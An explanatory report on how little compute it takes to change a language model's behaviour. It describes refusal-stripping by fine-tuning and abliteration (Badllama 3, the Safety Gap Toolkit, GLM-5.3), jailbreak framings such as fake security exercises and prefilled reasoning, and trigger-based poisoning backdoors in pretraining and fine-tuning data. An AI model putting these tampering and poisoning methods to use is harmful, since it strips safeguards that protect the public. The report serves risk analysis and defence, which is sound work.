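# The small compute cost of changing an AI model's behaviour, and what it means for tampering risk

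## Pretraining, fine-tuning and how their cost is counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Training a leading model from scratch takes months on thousands of specialised chips. Changing how the finished model behaves can take a millionth of that computation, or less. In *Badllama 3*, for instance, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals of a model with 70 billion weights in about half an hour on a single chip.

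Volkov did this by training the model a little further. Others edit the weights directly, or plant crafted documents in the training data before the model is trained. These are all forms of tampering, which means changing a model so that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, starts from random weights. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus of trillions of tokens from those before it. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage on almost any subject but does not consistently answer questions.

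The developer then shapes the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of instructions with good answers and human judgments about which of two answers is better. The model also learns to refuse some requests at this stage. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Anyone with access to the weights can fine-tune, and a tamperer uses the same procedure as the developer with different examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the pretraining of large commercial models at up to months and usually tens of millions of dollars, and a typical fine-tuning run at minutes to hours.

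Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, is a convenient reference point because Meta published the figures in its model card, though the model is old by the standards of late 2026. The larger of the two original sizes has 70 billion weights. Its pretraining covered more than 15 trillion tokens and took 6.4 million chip-hours. For fine-tuning, Meta used public instruction datasets and over 10 million human-annotated examples. Anyone who accepts the licence can download both the base model and the finished assistant.

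### Downloading a model and using it through a company

Llama 3 is an open-weight model, meaning people can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights and let customers send text to the model through an interface (an API), so every request passes through the company's computers.

Which safeguards work depends on whether the developer releases the model's weights. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are and cut off those who break the rules. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who holds the weights can switch off any filter that runs outside the model. Only the safeguards trained into the weights remain, and fine-tuning can change those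 too. A release is also irreversible. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot recall the downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

The distinction between open-weight and closed models is not sharp, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models as a service. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have undone trained refusals this way too. However, the company still holds the weights and can inspect the training data that a customer uploads.

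### Six operations per weight per token

Compute, in this field, is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run. Its unit is the FLOP, one operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple product gives a good estimate for most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A token counts again each time the run repeats it.

The six operations per weight for each token come from three rounds of work, each with one multiplication and one addition. In the first round, the model multiplies its inputs by the weights to make a prediction. The training procedure then works backwards from the error in two more rounds, which account for the other four operations. It calculates how the error depends on the inputs to each layer, to pass the correction down to the layer below, and how the error depends on the weights, to adjust them.

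For Llama 3 70B, the calculation is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter in the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the same figure. According to the chapter, one of Google's training chips would need 435 years for the job at full speed, and 8,960 of them would need about 44 days at 40 per cent of full speed.

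A second estimate uses Meta's chip-hours. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1*, a page of notes on the next version of the model family, lists working speeds of 380 to 430 trillion operations per second per chip. At 400 trillion, 6.4 million chip-hours come to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 50% more than the formula gives. Some of the gap may be arithmetic that the formula leaves out, and some may be due to chips running slower than Lockwood's figures. The gap hardly matters for ratios of a million to one.

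The formula needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent ones. These models divide parts of their network into many blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, therefore counts only the active experts in its methods page, *Estimation*. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion for any one token, so N in the formula is 3 billion. This reduces the compute for both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the ratio between them stays roughly the same. The machine must still hold all 30 billion weights in memory.

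### The compute fraction

The compute fraction is the compute spent on a modification divided by the compute spent on pretraining the same model. When both are ordinary training runs, the factors 6 and N cancel, leaving the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. For Llama 3, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, a compute fraction of one millionth corresponds to 15 million fine-tuning tokens. Training the 70-billion-weight model on that many tokens takes 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP, or a little over four hours on one chip running at 400 trillion operations per second.

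Expressing fine-tuning compute as a fraction of pretraining compute can hide the absolute amount. Meta pretrained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on the same quantity of text as the larger one, so a given fine-tuning dataset yields the same fraction for both, though the larger model takes almost nine times as much compute to change. If a developer doubles the pretraining text, the fraction halves, but the modification still takes the same amount of compute. The fraction means little for poisoned documents, because the attacker relies on the developer's own training run to change the model.

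Regulators also compare the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that makes a significant change to someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties. The indicative test for a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is over 300,000 times higher than the compute used by a modification that takes a millionth of the original. Regulators can use it to identify a company that has practically built a new model, but not someone who has removed an existing model's refusals.

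### Low-rank adapters

Plain fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and for a large model the first obstacle is memory. Along with each weight, the machine must store that weight's latest correction and some running averages that steady training, often at higher precision than the weight itself. For Llama 3 70B, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the weights at about 140 gigabytes and the running averages at about 560.

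Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It freezes the original weights, which are stored in large tables called matrices, and trains a small set of added numbers called an adapter. For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights. Instead of adjusting each weight separately, LoRA trains a 1,000 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 1,000 matrix, which together hold only 8,000 numbers. Their product is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which the model adds to the frozen one. The adjustment can follow only a few independent patterns, and the maximum number, four in this case, is called the adapter's "rank".

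Since only the adapter changes, only the adapter needs corrections and running averages. According to *LoRAFusion* (2025), full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes of memory per weight and adapter training little more than 2, a nearly eightfold reduction. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports a smaller reduction for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes with an adapter of 37.7 million numbers. At two bytes each, the 175 billion weights alone fill 350 gigabytes, so almost all the remaining memory holds the frozen model. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model does, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines. Fine-tuning with an adapter needs only slightly more than running the model does, so anyone with the hardware to run a model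 has nearly enough to fine-tune it.

Adapters reduce the arithmetic much less. Of the three rounds of work behind the factor of six, an adapter removes only the last, the calculation of corrections for the frozen weights. Training must still run the text forwards through the whole model and carry the error back. For a square matrix of N rows and an adapter of rank R, Thinking Machines calculate that full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-and-add pairs per token and the adapter takes 2N² + 6NR, which is slightly more than two-thirds as many when R is small. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) likewise finds that the work per layer drops from about three units to two. The total therefore falls from 6ND to roughly 4ND. Adapters let the job fit on one machine, but the factor of a million comes almost entirely from the small number of tokens.

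In experiments by Thinking Machines, small adapters matched full fine-tuning on small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but did worse when the data held more information than the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers, even adapters of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. A rank 1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million numbers. Thinking Machines estimates that the entire training run on mathematics problems supplied only about 320,000 bits of information, or roughly one bit per attempt.

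### Behaviour and capability

Capability is what a model is able to do, even if it usually declines, and behaviour is what it tends to do with what it has already learned. For example, a model might be trained on hundreds of locksmiths' manuals in pretraining and then learn in post-training to decline questions about opening locks. It is still capable of explaining a lock, and a short course of fine-tuning can reverse the refusals. Fine-tuning can make a model with no training data about locks just as willing to answer, but its instructions will be guesswork until it is taught the subject. The very small compute fractions are for changes of behaviour.

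Most of the evidence suggests that models acquire their knowledge during pretraining. Casper and colleagues cite several studies to that effect, though van Duijn and colleagues still list it as an open question whether post-training does more than make existing knowledge usable. Volkov's result is consistent with the first view, since refusals fell sharply while scores on standard tests barely changed. However, those tests were exam-style multiple choice, and the refusal measure recorded only whether the model attempted an answer, not how good the answer was.

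Capability and behaviour are also hard to measure separately. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Meta's model card lists 79.5 per cent for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 82.0 for the assistant, which suggests that post-training left the model's knowledge almost unchanged. For the previous generation, Llama 2 70B, the same card shows a fall from 69.7 to 52.9. The model is unlikely to have forgotten so much, and post-training probably changed how it responded to exam questions. If so, a test meant to measure capability was partly measuring behaviour.

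### Costs outside the fraction

A compute fraction usually counts only one fine-tuning run that worked. Poorly chosen fine-tuning settings can leave the model unchanged or incoherent. Thinking Machines repeated their training over a range of step sizes for every condition they compared, and a less practised person may also need many attempts. If ten runs fail for each one that succeeds, a fraction of a ten-millionth becomes about a millionth, so trial and error alone does not bring fine-tuning compute close to pretraining compute. The pretraining figure is also incomplete, because it leaves out the developer's pilot experiments and all of its post-training.

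A FLOP count measures almost none of the data and skilled labour that fine-tuning requires. Someone has to collect or write the examples, judge whether the modified model works well, and know how to fix a training run that goes wrong. Most of this work falls to the first person to make the modification. Volkov notes that an adapter that strips refusals takes up less than 100 megabytes, and that anyone with a copy of the same model can attach it without training anything.

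Running a modified model also takes memory and compute. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 70B does not fit on one of the 80-gigabyte chips that Meta trained it on. A model with a trillion weights, a size that today's leading models exceed, would fill 25 of them. Storing each weight less precisely can cut the memory needed to about a quarter. The forward pass takes two operations per weight per token, while full training takes six, so running a model on 45 million tokens uses as much compute as fine-tuning it on 15 million. Anyone who uses a modified model heavily will soon use more compute running it than they did modifying it.

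## What it costs to remove refusals from a released model

In 2023, researchers began to publish the cost of removing a model's refusals. Within a year, the reported cost for a model with 70 billion weights fell from under $200 to under $2.50. Removing refusals from the largest open-weight models of 2026 costs more, between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, but this is still a small fraction of the millions spent on pretraining them.

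### Early results

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. Training on about ten harmful examples cost well under a dollar and made the model answer requests it had previously refused. Training on harmless data also weakened the refusals, but less.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service conversations may unintentionally make it less cautious. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a threat in its own right, because the company may publish the weakened model or offer it as a service, and some of its users may intend harm.

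In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish trained an adapter for a model with downloadable weights, using a single chip and less than $200. With the adapter, the model refused very few of the harmful requests in their tests.

In 2024, Volkov removed the refusals from two Llama 3 models using the standard method of the time on one A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. The 8-billion-weight model took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents, while the 70-billion-weight model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. The smaller model also took half an hour on a free online service.

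According to Volkov, the job had taken hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. Much of the saving came from better methods and software. For example, storing the frozen weights less precisely let a 70-billion-weight model fit on one chip. But the timings don't include the work of writing the training examples. Volkov reused two collections from earlier papers in the same series, one with about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs and one with about 18,000. Anyone without them would have had to write or find such a collection first, although the ten examples in the GPT-3.5 experiment suggest that a much smaller one might be enough.

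### The compute fraction for Llama 3 70B

Volkov timed the runs but did not count their operations, so their share of pretraining compute can only be estimated. If the chip ran at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly the speed at which Meta's chips trained Llama 3, a 30-minute run would have used 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP. Pretraining took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the run's share would be 1.1 × 10^-7, or roughly one ten-millionth.

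The assumed speed is too high for an A100, which can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second at the precision most common in training. Real runs often reach only half of a chip's maximum. On the other hand, a newer chip could be faster than the assumption. The fraction moves within fairly narrow limits:

| Assumed time and speed | Compute used | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes at 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second | 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP | one part in 23 million |
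| 30 minutes at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second | 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP | one part in 9 million |
| 45 minutes at 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second | 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP | one part in 7.5 million |
| 30 minutes at 10^15 FLOP per second | 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP | one part in 3.5 million |

Half an hour on one chip is about one 13-millionth of the 6.4 million chip-hours Meta reported for pretraining. This check requires no assumption about chip speed.

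The number of examples also supports this. Training an adapter takes about four FLOP per weight per token, so 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP would cover about 2.6 million tokens. That is about 500 tokens for each of the 5,000 examples, a plausible length for a question with a full answer.

### Refusal as a direction in the activations

One of Volkov's methods involved no training. It relied on a discovery in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported the discovery in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

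When a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Unlike the weights, the activations depend on the text. In Llama 3 70B, each token's list has 8,192 entries, so one can think of it as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the entries. Researchers have found that many features of a text, such as its language or tone, correspond roughly to directions. The further the activations lie along a direction, the more strongly the corresponding feature is present.

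Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a single direction along which the activations for harmful requests differed from those for harmless ones. The models answered harmful requests when the researchers removed the activations' component along that direction, and refused harmless requests when they increased it.

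Removing the direction from a model's activations, as in the first experiment, might stop refusals simply by damaging the model. But damage alone is hard to accept as the reason the model in the second experiment refused to answer innocent questions in coherent sentences. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the direction helps to cause refusals and does not merely accompany them.

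Abliteration makes the removal permanent by changing the weights so that the model no longer produces activations along the refusal direction. This erases one dimension out of 8,192 and leaves the other 8,191 unchanged, so nearly everything else in the model stays intact. The model may also have used the erased dimension for other purposes, but the loss is small.

Abliteration involves no training, so a tamperer only has to run the model on some text and observe it. Volkov considered this the method in *Badllama 3* that takes the least compute, though a tamperer still needs some compute to find an edit that works well.

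The account in terms of one direction is a simplification. Abliterated models usually still refuse a few requests, so either something else contributes to refusals or the edit doesn't fully remove the direction. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the compute required, because most of the behaviour depends on a structure simple enough to remove without training.

### Models of different sizes

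The early studies looked at only a few models each, so it was possible that larger models would resist better, either because their developers had trained them more carefully or because refusal was more deeply embedded in them. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested five versions of Llama 3, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion.

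Researchers removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and, separately, by abliteration. The 405-billion-parameter model was too large for their eight-chip machine, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy and did not use abliteration on this model.

To measure willingness, the researchers asked each model 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and used a second language model to classify whether the answers complied. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related subjects that are harmless in themselves. They scored the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability as its next token. This method doesn't require a written answer, so it gives a score even for a model that would have refused.

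On the biology questions, most of the original Llama models complied less than 5 per cent of the time. The 70-billion-weight model, a later version called Llama 3.3, was already much more compliant than the others before tampering. After tampering, compliance rose to as much as 95 per cent. The models' knowledge hardly changed. Accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions ranged from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama to about 85 per cent for the largest, both before and after tampering.

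These results show no sign that larger models are better protected. The same 51 examples were used on models that differed in size by a factor of 800. The paper doesn't report computing time, but it can be estimated roughly. If the examples averaged 500 tokens and training went through them ten times, the run covered 255,000 tokens. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about one 60-millionth of the pretraining data, a smaller fraction than for Volkov's run. The estimate leaves out the search for good training settings, which the toolkit automates by trying several.

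Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy to get a score they call effective dangerous capability. A tampered model that complies with 95 per cent of dangerous requests would score 0.95 × 0.55, or 0.52, if it had the accuracy of the smallest Llama, and 0.81 if it had the accuracy of the largest. An intact model that complies with 5 per cent of requests would score about 0.04 even with the largest model's accuracy. The difference between the intact and tampered scores is the "safety gap" of the title, and it grows with the size of the model.

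The raw accuracies probably understate that growth, because guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, it knows about 40 per cent of them at 55 per cent accuracy and about 80 per cent at 85 per cent accuracy. By this estimate the largest Llama has twice the relevant knowledge of the smallest, though its raw score is only about one and a half times as high.

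For most of the models with their refusals intact, the combined score stayed below 0.05 at every size. The larger models contained more knowledge but refused at least as reliably, so a developer who tested only intact models would have seen almost no change between 1 billion and 405 billion weights.

Fine-tuning did reduce the quality of the models' answers. Dombrowski and colleagues also asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, grade the written answers. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in the larger models. The abliterated models scored about as well as the originals. The loss from fine-tuning had not shown up on the multiple-choice tests. This casts some doubt on Volkov's finding that fine-tuning barely affected performance, since Volkov also relied on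 multiple-choice tests. However, Volkov used far more examples, and they may have done less damage.

### Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.3

The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) covers a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators cut its refusals of harmful requests from 100 per cent to 5 per cent in about ten hours, for less than $500.

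A more expensive case followed in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The study, from Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

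Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, breaks that range down. The researchers tried each variant of an attack 50 times. Asked outright to attack a critical system, GLM-5.3 refused. When the researchers told it that the attack was part of a security exercise, it complied 64 per cent of the time. When they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it, as though it had already decided to help, it complied 92 per cent of the time. The abliterated version complied every time. (Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6 per cent.)

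The false cover story needs no computing beyond running the model, and it already worked in most attempts. Abliteration gives the tamperer more reliable compliance, which can matter a good deal when a model works through a long task on its own, because a single refusal may stop the work.

A model's resistance to clever prompts is a poor guide to its resistance to tampering. The American standards agency NIST found that the preceding model, GLM-5.2, was possibly more robust against such prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. It also said that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

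According to Vonk, Anthropic's abliteration of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 chip-hours, at a cost of roughly $4,400. Refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90 per cent to between 2 and 12 per cent, and the model did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced in such work would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), but any refusals it added in that time did not withstand the edit.

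Vonk points out that Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and stands to gain if open weights look dangerous. That is a reason to read the study's framing with care, but less of a reason to doubt its cost figures, because a company trying to exaggerate the danger would have had no motive to report a higher cost than earlier studies had.

### Why GLM-5.3 cost more

A compute fraction for GLM-5.3 has to be estimated from figures for its predecessors. Xu's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reports that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2. A comparison table in Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at the same size as the original GLM-5, with 744 billion weights, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. The GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026) gives 28.5 trillion training tokens for the original model. If GLM-5.3 had the same amount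 of pretraining, it used about 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is close to the figure for Llama 3 70B, because only the active weights of a mixture-of-experts model count in this calculation.

At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 2,200 chip-hours is 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about one part in 2,200 of pretraining compute. The experienced team's 600 hours are about one part in 8,000. These fractions are roughly 4,000 and 1,100 times the estimate for Volkov's half-hour run, although Volkov regarded abliteration as the cheapest method.

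The two figures differ partly because they cover different work. Volkov timed single runs with methods and data that were ready to use. If a practised team could have done Anthropic's work in 600 hours, nearly three-quarters of the 2,200 hours were needed only because Anthropic's team was doing it for the first time. Even the 600 hours probably include trying out different edits and measuring the results. Measuring refusals takes compute because the model has to answer many requests, and GLM-5.3 writes out its reasoning before each answer.

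Memory requirements also raise the cost. At two bytes per weight, 744 billion weights fill almost 1.5 terabytes, which takes 19 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At one byte per weight, they still take ten. Just holding the model in memory therefore uses between ten and 19 chip-hours every hour, whereas Volkov could fit a compressed Llama 3 70B on one chip.

The estimate of one part in 8,000 is probably much too high if it is meant to count only arithmetic. Running GLM-5.3 takes about 80 billion operations per token. At the assumed speed, 600 chip-hours could process some 11 billion tokens, far more than anyone should need to find one direction and test the edited model. The chips must have spent much of their time on something other than arithmetic, most likely moving weights in and out of memory, which limits how fast large models generate text. The real number of operations could easily be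 ten or a hundred times lower. The dollar cost stays the same because chip rental is charged by the hour.

The Kimi evaluation suggests that removing refusals from a very large model can cost less than thousands of dollars. Vonk's figures for GLM-5.3 imply a price of $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the $500 spent on Kimi, an even larger model, would buy 250 chip-hours. Pretraining GLM-5 would have taken about 4.7 million chip-hours at the assumed speed and cost around $9.5 million at the same price. This estimate excludes the extensive post-training that, according to Xu, set GLM-5.3 apart from its predecessor.

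### What a refusal rate leaves out

The refusal rates in these studies are not directly comparable. Volkov counted 11 ways of measuring whether attacks on safeguards succeed, eight of them with their own sets of questions. Some researchers read the answers themselves, some searched for stock refusal phrases, and others had a text classifier or another language model judge the answers. A search for stock phrases will count an answer as compliant if it opens cheerfully but contains nothing useful. The 5 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and the 2 to 12 per cent for GLM-5.3 are therefore not evidence that one model lost more of its refusals than the other.

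Even for a single model, the refusal rate before tampering depends on how the requests are worded. GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests, but it usually complied when the researchers described an attack as an exercise. A fall from 90 per cent to 5 per cent therefore measures the effect of tampering on blunt requests. People who already know how to word a request so that the model complies gain less from tampering.

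A model that complies with a request does not necessarily give useful help. In Volkov's results, every known method did badly on the test set's requests for copyrighted text. This is probably because the test checks whether the model reproduces the text, and a model that no longer refuses still cannot recite a passage it has not memorized.

The combined score in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which multiplies compliance by accuracy, is meant to deal with this, but it assumes that a model is about as good at dangerous questions as it is at harmless ones on related subjects. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score is too high if models do worse on the dangerous ones. The question format also matters, because recognising the right answer among four is easier than writing correct instructions from start to finish, and instructions with one wrong step may be worthless. A direct test would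 put realistic dangerous requests to the model and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and say that publishing one could be a security risk.

The checks for lost ability are similarly narrow. Trivia questions and science exams call for short answers, while the tasks that worry people most tend to have many steps. If tampering gave a model a 1 per cent chance of an extra mistake at each step, it would complete a hundred steps without such a mistake only 37 per cent of the time, although its exam scores would barely change. The science questions can't show whether the abliterated GLM-5.3 has a weakness of this kind.

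Researchers can measure how useful a model's harmful help is most directly in cybersecurity, because an attack program either works or fails when run in a sealed test environment. In Anthropic's tests, as Vonk reports them, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. The score still depends on the scoring rules, though. The US government's AI evaluation centre gave GLM-5.3 61 per cent on the same benchmark, compared with 12 per cent by Anthropic's count. The centre took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success.

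## How few poisoned documents can plant a behaviour

Removing refusals requires access to the finished model, either as downloaded weights or through a fine-tuning service, but data poisoning does not. A poisoner writes documents that link some cue to a chosen response and leaves them where a developer is likely to collect training text. The model then learns the link during the developer's own training run. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

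In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor in models of four sizes. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in either.

### The assumption of a fixed percentage

Earlier researchers usually described a poisoner as controlling some share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set this share at 0.1 per cent and trained models of up to 7 billion weights. Souly and colleagues point out that every model was trained on the same amount of text. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and a common rule is about 20 tokens per weight.

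If a poisoner needs a fixed percentage of the training text, larger models are safer because they are trained on more text and so require more poison. At 0.1 per cent, a poisoner would need 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 260 million for one with 13 billion. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so poisoning it would take 15 billion, or about nine million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

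Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how someone might place that text in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired addresses and put new content there. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could also alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens by editing its articles. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, describe the monetary cost of such methods as low.

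However, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Altering 6.5 per cent of those documents would affect roughly 0.004 per cent of the dataset. That is far below the 0.1 per cent that Zhang and colleagues assumed, but vastly more than 250 documents, so how serious the threat is depends on whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters.

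### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

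The behaviour they planted was harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. They chose this partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only after post-training has trained the model to refuse.

The researchers measured the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the backdoor failed. They tested no number in between, so the smallest number that works could be anywhere from 101 to 250.

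In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a saved copy. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and again the number of poisoned documents largely determined how often the trigger worked.

The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned documents when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch of training text. When poisoned documents filled entire batches of 1,024 sequences, it took about four batches, or some 4,000 documents, to plant the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a minimum number of successive weight adjustments, one per batch, which a few dense batches cannot supply. This would not hinder a poisoner whose documents end up scattered across a huge corpus.

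The researchers then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger slowly became less reliable. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of clean training removed about the same amount of the effect. The backdoor also became more precise. At first, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set it off, but they soon stopped doing so, which would make accidental discovery less likely.

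Graf and colleagues provide a partial check at smaller scale. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on 40 tokens per weight, adding text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They set the poison as a percentage of the training text, but some models of different sizes received roughly equal amounts. About 260,000 poisoned tokens raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured company by 9.5 percentage points. About 284,000 raised a 709-million-weight model's preference by 11.1 points, although it had read 11 times as much text. With ten times as much poison, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. For these models too, the amount of poison mattered much more than its share.

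### The developer pays for the compute

For the 13-billion-weight model, processing the 250 poisoned documents takes about 0.00016 per cent of the pretraining compute. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so together they contain 420,000 tokens, which take 6 × 13 billion × 420,000, or about 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP. Pretraining on the full 260 billion tokens takes 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, one chip would process the poisoned documents in 82 seconds and the whole dataset in about 14,000 hours.

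This is about a twentieth of the compute estimated for Volkov's half-hour run on Llama 3 70B, but it is a larger fraction of pretraining compute because the 13-billion-weight model was pretrained with much less. If 250 documents were also enough for Llama 3 70B, which nobody has shown, they would make up one part in 36 million of its pretraining data.

The poisoner doesn't pay for training the model and only has to write the documents and get them into the dataset. The poisoned fraction of the training data is a better guide to how hard these documents are for the developer to find, since they account for only one token in every 620,000.

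### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

A poisoner might also reach the smaller datasets that developers use for post-training, for instance as a contractor who writes examples. Souly and colleagues tested poisoning at this stage by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

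They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the switch to German. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the trigger worked more than 80 per cent of the time once there were between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest. The number needed depended on how strongly each training step adjusted the weights, and ranged from 20 to 90 across the settings they tried.

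The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where S is the success rate, n the size of the dataset and p the number of poisoned examples:

S = (2/n)^(0.9^p)

Solving for p gives the number needed for a chosen success rate:

p = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/S)] / ln(1/0.9)

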